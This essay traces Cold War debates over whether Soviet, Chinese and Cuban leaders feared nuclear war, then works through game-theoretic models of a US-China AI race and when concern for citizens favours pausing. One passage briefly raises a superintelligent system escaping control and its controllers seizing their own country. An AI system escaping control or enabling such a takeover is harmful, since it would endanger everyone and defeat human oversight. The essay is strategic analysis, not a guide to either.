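Americans had read Soviet military writing as proof that Moscow believed it could win a nuclear war. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, warned that the directive, PD-59, could just as "easily convince" the Soviets "that we have such options and such beliefs." According to the National Security Archive's account, reposted by Cuba Independiente (2012), later research probably proved him right.

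### What Soviet officials said afterwards

The best evidence on the Pipes debate came from the Soviet side. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), produced at the contractor BDM for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, reported interviews with former Soviet generals, military analysts and weapons specialists. Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), compared the Soviet testimony with declassified American intelligence estimates and interviews with senior American officials of the period.

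The Soviet interviewees described leaders who were frightened of nuclear war. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) recounts a 1972 exercise at which the Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85% of their industry, well above both of McNamara's thresholds. Brezhnev then had to press a button. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?"

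A Soviet Defence Ministry study in 1968 concluded that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first, and in 1981 the General Staff judged that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. Official ideology still held that the country could survive a nuclear war, but according to the interviews nobody in the leadership believed it. Burr and Savranskaya conclude that this evidence does not support Pipes's view.

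He was right, though, that the Soviets wanted to have more missiles than the United States and kept open the option of a pre-emptive strike, meaning one launched when the enemy seems about to attack. Brezhnev renounced that option in 1980. The interviewees put much of this behaviour down to fear, and almost all had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. They also blamed the arms industry, which built weapons that the armed forces had not requested and resisted cuts because they would cause unemployment.

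The Soviet generals saw aggressive intent in American missile silos, as Pipes did in Soviet ones, but from opposite evidence. Satellite photographs showed that the American silos were relatively poorly protected and close together. Because missiles in such silos would not survive an attack, the generals concluded that they were meant for a first strike. Pipes had taken the strong protection of Soviet silos as evidence of an aggressive strategy.

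The Soviet suspicion had some basis, since the American war plan also consistently included a pre-emptive option. American officials could sound as casual about surviving a nuclear war as the Soviets Pipes described. T.K. Jones, a Pentagon official under Ronald Reagan, told the journalist Robert Scheer that people should dig holes and cover them with earth, and that with enough shovels "everybody's going to make it". A Soviet analyst could have used such remarks to make Pipes's argument about the United States.

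There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the interviews. The officers may have misremembered, and having served a defeated state, they had an interest in looking sensible. Their accounts of the leaders' feelings were mostly second-hand, since Brezhnev had died in 1982 and could not be interviewed. Hines left BDM before the report was finished, and Andrew Marshall, who had commissioned it, was not fully persuaded that the arms industry had determined the size of Soviet forces.

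Documents from the time support part of the testimony. In a secret speech published in History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it his agency's main objective from 1981 "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". He was speaking to his own officers, so he had little reason to pretend for the benefit of foreigners. The speech corroborates the fear of an American attack, but neither it nor Brezhnev's trembling shows whether each man feared for his people, his government or himself.

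### Mao in Moscow

Mao Zedong gave Americans a much more alarming text to interpret. He told a meeting of the world's Communist parties in November 1957 that a nuclear war might kill a third of humanity, or 900 million people, and that this estimate was probably too low (Mao, 1957, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*). Even if half died, he said, "it would not be that bad". He argued that the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover in 50 or 100 years.

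Many Americans believed that Mao and China's other rulers didn't care how many people died. In January 1963, President Kennedy privately told the French minister André Malraux that the Chinese attached a lower value to human life and would be prepared to sacrifice hundreds of millions of their own people. His administration later considered ways to stop China from building a nuclear bomb, including the use of force.

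The rest of the speech supports a different reading. Mao called the prospect of such a war "very scary" and said the imperialists would be imposing it on a China that did not want it. He said the "bottom line" was that the Communist countries needed fifteen years of peace, and that China had no atomic bomb, "just grenades". A leader in that position has good reason to say he does not fear nuclear weapons, because a threat works only on someone who seems afraid. Mao (1958), in *Speech, Mao Zedong at the Fifteenth Meeting of the Supreme State Council*, came close to saying this ten months later. He said that the Americans feared war and "we also fear war", so the question was who feared it more. In that autumn's crisis over the island of Quemoy, he ordered his gunners not to fire on American ships.

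Mao's exact words in Moscow are weak evidence of his views. The English text was translated from a Russian record of a speech he gave in Chinese, and he later edited a Chinese version himself. But he seems to have exaggerated his indifference to nuclear war for effect, since his conduct in 1958 fits that reading better.

That does not mean Mao valued his people's lives. In the same speech he predicted that China might overtake England in steel output in fifteen years. That ambition helped drive the Great Leap Forward, so his prediction about steel was a better guide to how many Chinese people would die under him than his remark about nuclear war.

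### Castro's letter

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He thought air strikes on particular targets were more likely than an invasion. But if the Americans did invade to occupy the island, he wrote, "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever" (JFK Library translation). He added that "however harsh and terrible the solution, there would be no other."

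People still disagree about what Castro was asking for. When Havana published the letter in 1990, one newspaper report was headlined *Letter shows Castro opposed pre-emptive strike against U.S* (Deseret News, 1990). The Center for Free Cuba, a group opposed to his government, titled its account *Castro sends letter to Khrushchev requesting nuclear first strike on USA* (2022). The archivists who summarised *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (Castro, 1962) thought he seemed to suggest a retaliatory strike if the United States attacked Cuba. Much of the disagreement is over words, because he wanted the Soviet Union to use nuclear weapons first, but only after an American invasion had begun.

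Castro's expectation that Cuba would be destroyed matters more to the question of what rulers value. Coyula, in *He Failed to Immolate His People to End Yankee Imperialism*, reads his letter of 26 October as a willingness to sacrifice the Cuban people, and his letter of 31 October supports her reading. Khrushchev had objected that Cuba would have burned first. Castro replied that the Cubans had known they would be annihilated, but he did not say how many of them he had asked.

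Twenty years later Castro seemed easier to deter. According to the interviews that Burr and Savranskaya summarise, he pressed Moscow in the early 1980s to take a harder line with Washington and even suggested nuclear strikes. He stopped after Soviet officials explained what strikes on the United States would do to Cuba's environment. If the story is true, he may have stopped just because he learned about the damage. But he also had a country and a government to lose by then, whereas in 1962 he was writing about an invasion that would have ended his revolution anyway. A ruler about to lose power may accept the destruction of people he would protect at other times.

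### What the planners needed to know

Signs of toughness, such as past losses, war plans and rulers' boasts, misled Americans most by suggesting that Communist leaders could contemplate mass death calmly. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the 1995 study concluded that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness and underestimate how strongly fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders.

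American officials were also too optimistic in coming to regard a pre-emptive Soviet strike as unlikely, when Soviet leaders had not ruled one out. This mistake could have been disastrous in a crisis. A president who thought the Soviets too sensible to strike first might have put his forces on alert as a precaution. Soviet commanders might have taken the alert for the start of an attack, and the fear that had kept Soviet leaders from choosing war could then have led them to start one.

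McNamara's mirror imaging came closer to the truth than Pipes's reading of history, but it was not reliable. Someone using it in 1959 would have wrongly predicted that Mao would end the Great Leap once he knew that people were starving. Brezhnev's public statements were even closer to the truth than McNamara's mirror imaging, but Washington had no way to know that. Mikhail Gorbachev later took unilateral steps partly because statements like Brezhnev's had persuaded so few people. Even a correct reading of Soviet fears would not have shown whether Moscow could be trusted on other matters, since the same government was running a secret biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty.

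Planners could deter Soviet leaders without knowing whether those leaders cared about their people. Assured destruction threatened the population, the economy, the army and the Party all at once, so a leader who valued any of them had a reason not to attack. PD-59 emphasized the army and the Party in case Soviet leaders valued only those. The long nuclear peace is not evidence that rival governments care about their people, because one would expect it as much from leaders who wanted only to keep their jobs as from leaders who loved their citizens.

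Hinton and others cite the Cold War as a precedent for cooperation on AI. It is fair evidence that enemies may share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but not that concern for ordinary people restrained the Soviet side. Nobody ever found out how Soviet leaders would have weighed the war Pipes had in mind, one that killed 20 million of their citizens but left the Party in power.

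## How valuing survival changes the incentives to race

Researchers who model an AI race represent a ruler's values as a few numbers and work out how he would behave if those numbers were right. They don't try to discover what rulers actually value, which McNamara and Pipes found so difficult, so their models can't show whether Xi or an American president cares about his people. The models do help with a question that the first four claims leave open, which is whether a ruler who dreads a catastrophe would still want to race while his rival holds back. He is in a prisoner's dilemma if he would, and in a trust game if he wouldn't.

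### Enmity

The founding model came from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Racing to the Precipice* describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

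A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's project succeeds. The *e* stands for enmity, which here means the highest risk of disaster that a team would accept to turn a certain defeat into a victory. It ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins and would accept no risk, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster and would accept any risk short of certainty.

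A ruler's enmity depends partly on his concern for his citizens. Two rulers may dread defeat equally, but if one of them thinks his people would survive it, and cares a great deal that they do, he will accept less risk to avoid losing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who took an extreme position of this kind on the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Cold War Americans who would rather have been dead than red had an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model.

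Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and with enmity *e*, winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which happens 1/*n* of the time with *n* equal teams. The gain equals the expected loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and if this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams and *µ* = 1, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time, while an enmity of one half gives complete safety and no risk of disaster.

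The next table gives the risk of disaster when *µ* is 2, calculated from the model's formulas. Differences in capability matter more in this case, because they can be twice as large as the most a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
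| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra rivals make this race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does knowing who is ahead, because a team that knows it is only slightly ahead will cut its precautions to keep that lead. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it would choose a safety level of 0.3 and accept a 70% chance of disaster.

That result assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees victory, and according to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it holds only when small leads are decisive. Otherwise, rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less, and openness can make the race safer. Both papers are about knowing a rival's capability, but a ruler in a trust game needs to know whether the rival has stopped.

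### A catastrophe worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assigns the catastrophe its own numerical value. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. But the mathematics is short enough to check by hand.

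In their model, two governments each choose once, either to pause (*s* = 1) or to race (*s* = 0.85, a 15% risk of catastrophe if that government wins). A ruler gets 1 if he wins safely and 1 − *W* if his rival wins safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. He gets −*C* if there is a catastrophe. The catastrophe cost *C* can be far above 1, which means that the catastrophe can matter much more to him than the prize. If *s* is his own safety level and *r* is his rival's, his expected payoff is:

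P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

The 15% is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If both governments "pause" in their model, one of them still eventually wins and builds superintelligence with no risk, and each has an even chance of being the winner. The model therefore compares a reckless race with a slow, perfectly safe one.

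Racing brings a gain in speed of *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* measures how uncertain the technology is, and so how much luck decides the winner. If *σ* is 0.1, *B* is 1.5, and a government that races when an equally capable rival does not wins 82% of the time. The table shows one ruler's expected payoffs when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and *C* is 4.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
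| Ruler pauses | 0.500 | −0.308 |
| Ruler races | 0.204 | −0.175 |

The 0.204 for racing alone, for example, is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 4). The ruler does best to pause if his rival pauses and to race if his rival races, so this is a trust game.

Two thresholds determine which game equally capable governments are playing. A mutual pause is stable, meaning that neither side gains by leaving it, if:

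*C* ≥ ½ × *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) − 1

Pausing is best whatever the rival does if:

*C* ≥ ½ × *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) − 1

With *W* = 1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. Below 1.6, the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would prefer a mutual pause. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust game. Above 8.9, both pause. The fourth outcome, in which only the leader pauses, can occur only when the governments differ in capability.

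If losing is less terrible, the thresholds fall. With *W* = 0.7, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. They also fall if luck matters more, because cutting corners then does less to improve the chance of winning. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 while keeping *W* at 1 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

*W* and *C* can be combined into Armstrong's enmity, which equals *W*/(1 + *C*). Expressed as enmity, the thresholds are the same at both values of *W* when *σ* is 0.1. A ruler races whatever his rival does if he would accept more than about a 39% risk of catastrophe to escape defeat, and pauses whatever his rival does if he would accept less than about 10%. Roussel and colleagues present a *C* above 1 as a departure from the older model, but an enmity of 0.1 in that model already describes a ruler who thinks catastrophe is ten times as bad as defeat. The trust game probably comes more from their other change, making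 each government choose between two policies instead of adjusting its safety level by degrees.

### How much confidence a ruler needs

Between the two thresholds, what a ruler should do depends on how likely he thinks his rival is to pause. In the example with *C* = 4, pausing gains him 0.296 if the rival pauses (0.500 − 0.204) and costs him 0.133 if the rival races (0.308 − 0.175). If *q* is the chance that the rival pauses, he should pause when 0.296*q* is greater than 0.133(1 − *q*), which means when *q* is above 31%. The same calculation for other values of *C*, with *W* still at 1, gives:

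| Catastrophe cost | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 1 | No amount is enough |
| 2 | 79% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 8 | 3% |
| 10 | None |

When *C* doubles from 2 to 4, the confidence a ruler needs in his rival before acting falls steeply, from near certainty to a suspicion that the rival might behave well.

Much of *C* may come from self-preservation rather than concern for citizens, since a catastrophe that kills everyone also kills the ruler. Suppose half of the catastrophes a race might cause would kill everyone, and the other half would kill tens of millions but leave the ruler safe and in office. A selfish ruler might put the first kind at 4 and the second at 0, an average of 2. A ruler who loved his people might put them at 10 and 6, an average of 8. The selfish ruler would need 79% confidence in his rival to hold back, while the other would need 3%. These values are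 invented, and a selfish ruler who put his own death at 2 would have an average of 1 and would race regardless. But the example shows that the presumption of concern could make a large difference even where self-preservation already gives a ruler some reason to hold back.

The presumption of concern also affects what each ruler expects of the other, so trust can spread from the most frightened rulers to less frightened ones. A rival whose *C* is above 8.9 will pause whatever happens. A ruler with a *C* of 4 should therefore pause if he sees at least a 31% chance that his rival's *C* is that high. A ruler with a *C* of 3 needs a 48% chance that his rival will pause, but he can count both those rivals and any rival with a *C* of 4 who has reasoned in this way.

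Suspicion spreads in the same way. Suppose a ruler with a *C* of 2 sees a 25% chance that his rival's *C* is below 1.6. Such a rival would certainly race, so the ruler can be at most 75% confident that his rival will pause, and he needs to be 79% confident to pause himself. He therefore races, and a rival who foresees this may race too, even if the rival's *C* is 4. Both care about their people's survival and prefer a mutual pause. Saying so would not help much, since a government that meant to race would say the same.

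### The government that is behind

When one government has a lead, the ½ in each threshold becomes the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Suppose the leader's chance is 88% and the follower's is 12%, with *W* and *σ* unchanged.

| Catastrophe cost for both | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.4 | Both race |
| About 1.4 to 3.6 | Only the leader pauses |
| Above about 3.6 | Both pause |

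A leader this far ahead would join a mutual pause even if *C* were 0, because he will probably win anyway and has no reason to add a 15% risk of ruin. The follower gives up more by pausing. Racing while the leader pauses would raise his chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so he needs a *C* of about 3.6 before he will pause too. Roussel and colleagues call the middle case "subversion". American opponents of a pause worry about this case, in which a cautious United States stops and China uses the time to catch up.

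The leading country's concern for its own people cannot prevent this. In the model, if the United States is ahead, the stability of a mutual pause depends on how much China's rulers fear a catastrophe. American fear matters mostly because it might lead Washington to pause alone. If China took the lead, stability would depend on how much an American president feared a catastrophe. This is awkward for anyone who thinks democracies value their citizens' lives more, because that concern matters most in the country that is behind.

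### When holding back alone saves nobody

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), finds the same two games in an even simpler model. Two equal countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Exactly one of them will build AGI, which is worth *A* to that country and *B* to the other. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates builds it with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which has to account for both how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

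A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of coming first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c*, and a trust game, which the paper calls a coordination game, if it is less. In a trust game, each country holds back only if it is confident enough that the other will too, and the confidence it needs is the gain divided by *c*. For example, if *A* − *B* is 1 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3. With a *c* of 0.2, both countries accelerate. With a *c* of 0.4, each needs to be 75% sure that the other will hold back, and with a *c* of 3, it needs to be 10% sure.

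The figure shrinks as *c* grows but never reaches zero. However much a ruler in the RAND model fears for his people, he will race if he is sure that his rival will, whereas a sufficiently frightened ruler in Roussel's model pauses anyway. The models differ because in RAND's a single racer is enough to inflict the full harm on everyone, so holding back alone saves nobody. In Roussel's model a government that pauses alone still wins 18% of the time, and its victory is safe, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. The second threshold is so high, at 8.9, because only a very frightened ruler would accept a much greater chance of defeat for that reduction.

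The RAND assumption seems closer to how either government would see a real race. Few officials in Washington or Beijing would expect their country to win if it stopped racing, so fear alone probably wouldn't make either government stop first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that the risk of shared ruin doesn't deter AI rivals the way the threat of retaliation deters nuclear powers.

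### The trust-dilemma argument

Katzke and Futerman also conclude that the race is a trust game, but they start from the premises of people who want the United States to race. Those people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, a race is dangerous at every stage. A nuclear-armed rival that believed it was about to lose might attack the leader's data centres. A system strong enough to defeat any army would be ruinous if it escaped control, and a government in a hurry would have less time to learn how to control it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could take over their own country.

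They conclude that each government would rather neither side built superintelligence, and would build it only if it feared the other was doing so. Someone who wants to dominate the world would be tempted to race even if no one else did, and some people who talk about winning the AI race do seem to want more than safety. A ruler may also welcome the chance to take over his own country instead of fearing it, as Hinton's remark about suppressing dissent implies.

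Katzke and Futerman say that a treaty could work with far from perfect verification, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. Their illustrative payoffs support this if read as the text describes, with 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice in every case.) A government then does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But another example in the same paper requires far more confidence. The United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. On those numbers, it would hold back only if it were more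 than 90% sure that China would too.

The difference between 11% and 90% comes from how bad holding back alone is assumed to be. The payoff table scores it 0, only slightly worse than the 1 for a mutual race. The example treats Chinese victory as no better than human extinction, which is an enmity of 1. If war and domestic takeover raised the danger of building from 10% to 50%, the confidence needed would fall to 50%, still well above the 11% at which loose verification would be good enough. A ruler who cares about his citizens' survival, and not only his state's independence, would consider Chinese victory less bad than extinction, which would lower the figure further.

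Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also describe the competition as a stag hunt, but for reasons that have little to do with survival. They point out that one country can use an AI model without leaving less of it for the other, and that both gain from trade in chips and from avoiding mistakes. This is a fair argument for trade, but it doesn't show that a ruler would give up a chance of decisive military advantage.

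*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, has a less hopeful starting point, a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Root then added "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive attack, and each made competition worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appeared only when he included existential and other large risks that accumulate over time. This result agrees with the other models that a shared danger can change governments' incentives. However, those models let governments only race or pause, so they leave out the option of holding a rival back by force or theft.

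### Two governments that choose once

Most of these models treat each country as a single person with one set of values, but *C* and *W* reflect the values of whoever makes the decision. An American president facing an election may fear the blame for losing to China next year more than a catastrophe that would probably come under a successor. That would raise his *W* and lower his *C* even if he valued American lives just as much. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing the four-year presidential cycle as an example. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the pace of development, but in the United States private companies do most of the work, and a president who wanted to pause would first have to make them stop.

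A third capable country would probably make restraint harder. Roussel and colleagues expect this, and it is consistent with Armstrong's model, in which the risk is higher with five teams than with two. If a ruler needs two rivals to pause and is 80% sure that each will, he can be only 64% sure that both will, assuming they act independently.

Several researchers have relaxed the assumption that governments choose only once. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does each country earns ordinary returns from its AI. If one country breaks a pause, both race from then on. If ordinary returns are the same whether countries race or pause, a mutual pause can hold when *c* is greater than the gain from racing alone multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in that round. With a gain of 0.3 and a *c* of 0.1, both countries would race if they chose only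 once. But if the chance of AGI is only 10% a round, the expected gain from cheating for one round falls to 0.03, below *c*, and the pause can hold.

The threat of a future race can therefore sustain a pause between rulers who are not frightened enough to keep it otherwise. The threat works only if each ruler can detect the other's cheating, and it weakens as AGI comes closer. It also weakens if faster development makes more money in the meantime, which seems likely in an industry that sells each new model. According to the RAND paper, long-term cooperation depends on a mutual pause bringing higher ordinary returns than a mutual race.

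*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at every moment, from a full stop to a sprint. When the danger is neither very low nor very high, lasting restraint and a lasting race are both possible, as in the one-move trust game. Greater danger, faster progress in safety and more patience all favour restraint, but a race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI. The trust game therefore does not appear to depend on governments choosing only once, though firms that care about profits are an imperfect stand-in for rulers who care about survival.

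The value of restraint also depends on how long it lasts. In simulations from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if two countries race at full speed. A 12-month pause by one country, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%, and a 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27%. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer, because the leading country would be overtaken if it paused alone for more than a year. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%.

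These figures rest on the assumption that the danger ends once the first country has finished its system safely. If the follower still finishes its own system, the chance after 24 months is 79%, almost as bad as a full race. Armstrong's and Roussel's models share this optimistic assumption, because only the winner's precautions count in them. Without it, a ruler who feared for his people would gain less from a pause of fixed length and more from an agreement that also covered what the follower did next.

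The models also assume that both governments see the same risk, but governments that value survival equally may still disagree about how risky racing is. If a ruler in Roussel's model thought racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, with the same gain in speed, a mutual pause would be stable for him only if *C* were at least about 6.8. He would pause regardless of what his rival did only if *C* were at least about 32.

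## When a shared catastrophe does not restrain rivals

In the models described so far, a ruler who fears a catastrophe more has more reason to hold back. David Tan, a finance scholar at Macquarie University, disputes this for the last stage of a race, when a government must decide whether to deploy the first AGI. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, he argues that the size of the possible disaster should not affect the decision, because the government would suffer the same disaster if its rival deployed first. If he is right, a ruler's concern for his people will not make him race any less hard.

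### Why the disaster drops out

In the model, the first of two governments to deploy (the leader) pays a cost *I*. Its AGI is safe with probability π and is then worth *V*, of which the other government (the follower) gets a share *S*. If the AGI is unsafe, both governments lose *D*. A ruler who cares about his citizens has a larger *D*, so it plays the same part as the catastrophe cost *C* in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The expected payoffs are:

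Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Leading is better than following whenever *V* is above *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], whatever the value of *D*.

It does appear in a second threshold, the value above which deployment is worth its risk. The leader expects a gain only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π]. Suppose deployment costs 1, the winner takes everything (*S* = 0) and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe.

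| Loss from a disaster (*D*) | A government would rather lead than follow if *V* is above | Deployment is worth its risk if *V* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 200 | 1.25 | 51.25 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If *V* is 3 and *D* is 20, the leader expects to lose 2.6 and the follower 4. Each government would rather be the leader, although the leader expects to be worse off than if AGI had never existed. Raising *D* to 200 increases the losses to 38.6 and 40, but leading is still better by 1.4. The region also widens as *D* grows, so a worse disaster leads governments to deploy at an expected loss in more situations.

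Tan applied this to the United States and China in the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a shorter version for a policy audience. He wrote that both governments understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first.

Tan contrasts their position with that of a government considering a nuclear first strike. In that case, π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, and *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. A government that waits suffers no attack, so waiting is worth 0, and the government should strike only if *V* is above [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π. With the same numbers, that threshold rises from 6.25 when *D* is 20 to 51.25 when *D* is 200, so a government needs more to gain from a strike when retaliation would do more damage. He thinks that AGI lacks this safeguard because a government that waits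 is no safer from the disaster.

### A caring government that trusts only itself

So far both governments are equally careful. If a government thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with a lower probability π_rival, *D* no longer cancels. In a winner-takes-all race, the advantage of leading becomes:

π_self*V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If a government's own system has an 80% chance of being safe, its rival's has a 70% chance, and *D* is 20, the premium is 2, twice the cost of deployment. That government would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it rather than let its rival go first. If *D* is 200, the premium is 20.

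Concern for citizens makes the race worse when each ruler trusts his own engineers more than his rival's. The more a ruler has to lose from a disaster, the more reason he has to make sure that his own engineers build the system. Both rulers may sincerely believe that their own engineers are the safer choice, though they can't both be right. Hinton thinks China's leaders understand the danger better than Washington does. If those leaders agree, they would have a reason to build the system first.

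Contrary to many people's hopes, Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would do little to frighten governments into cooperating, because it would mainly raise their estimates of *D*. He thinks it would speed up a race between governments that each consider themselves the safer developer. But governments might also learn from a disaster that their own systems are less safe than they had thought. If both lowered π from 80% to 50%, the threshold for deploying first would rise from 1.25 to 2, so even in Tan's model a disaster could slow the race somewhat.

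### Liability and a shared prize

Tan's first remedy is a loss that only the leader can suffer. A developer would have to deposit money before deploying an AGI and would forfeit it if the AGI lacked independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be 2*D* to make the leader as cautious as someone who counted both countries' losses. With *D* at 20, a deposit of 40 raises the threshold for deploying first from 1.25 to 11.25.

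Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit worth twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks the scheme would work best against disasters that people would survive, and that a smaller deposit would still help. But in his formula the developer loses the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, while in his text the developer loses it for skipping certification, even if the AGI proves safe. The larger problem between states is that somebody would have to hold the deposit and be able to refuse to return it to Washington or Beijing.

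The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received half of *V*, neither government would gain by going first. For the governments to be as cautious as someone who counted both countries' losses, the follower would have to receive about 44% of *V* when *D* is 20 and 49% when *D* is 200. The winner would therefore have to promise nearly half the prize and keep that promise to a country it could, by Tan's account, dominate completely.

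### The option of nobody deploying

The follower's payoff in Tan's model is what a government gets when its rival deploys now. The model therefore compares deploying with having a rival deploy, and leaves out the possibility that nobody does. His nuclear example includes that possibility, which is why *D* matters there. If waiting were worth 0 in the AGI case as well, the threshold there would also be 6.25 or 51.25. The nuclear case also depends on what each side expects the other to do. The Soviet officers who expected an American first strike did not think that waiting meant survival, and their fear of nuclear war gave them a reason to strike early.

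Tan defends the omission in his reply to Abraham and colleagues, whose model has a trust game when the shared danger is large enough. He says they describe governments choosing whether to start a race, whereas his governments are already in one. Each therefore takes the other's acceleration for granted. This assumption about the rival may be realistic, but the conclusion that catastrophe does not deter governments depends on it. A government that is developing AGI quickly can still decide not to deploy it.

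Tan's own formula for safety gives both governments a reason to wait. The chance that an AGI is safe is 1 − exp(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast researchers learn. If λ is 0.2 a year, extending the research from eight years to twelve would cut the risk of disaster from 20% to 9%. When Tan writes that waiting has no effect on the likelihood of catastrophe, he must mean waiting alone while the rival deploys at once.

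The table restores the missing option. It uses the earlier figures (*V* = 3, *D* = 20) and counts a world in which nobody deploys as 0. If both governments try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Government waits | 0 | −4 |
| Government deploys | −2.6 | −3.3 |

This is a trust game, as any example in the suicide region would be. The region is the range in which leading is better than following and a lone deployer expects a loss, and in this model those two conditions produce a trust game. Tan shows that a larger *D* widens the region, which means that it also turns some prisoner's dilemmas into trust games.

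A larger *D* also makes cooperation easier to reach in the trust game. The next table shows how confident a government must be that its rival will wait before it should wait too. In the first case, the government thinks each side's system has an 80% chance of being safe. In the second, it gives its rival's system only a 70% chance.

| Loss from a disaster (*D*) | Confidence needed, rival equally safe | Confidence needed, rival less safe |
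|---|---|---|
| 5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 8 | 78% | 85% |
| 20 | 21% | 40% |
| 200 | 2% | 22% |

The saviour premium still exists but is weaker. A government that thinks itself the safer developer has more reason to wait as *D* rises, but the confidence it needs never falls below 20%. That minimum would be 50% if the government gave the rival's system only a 40% chance of being safe.

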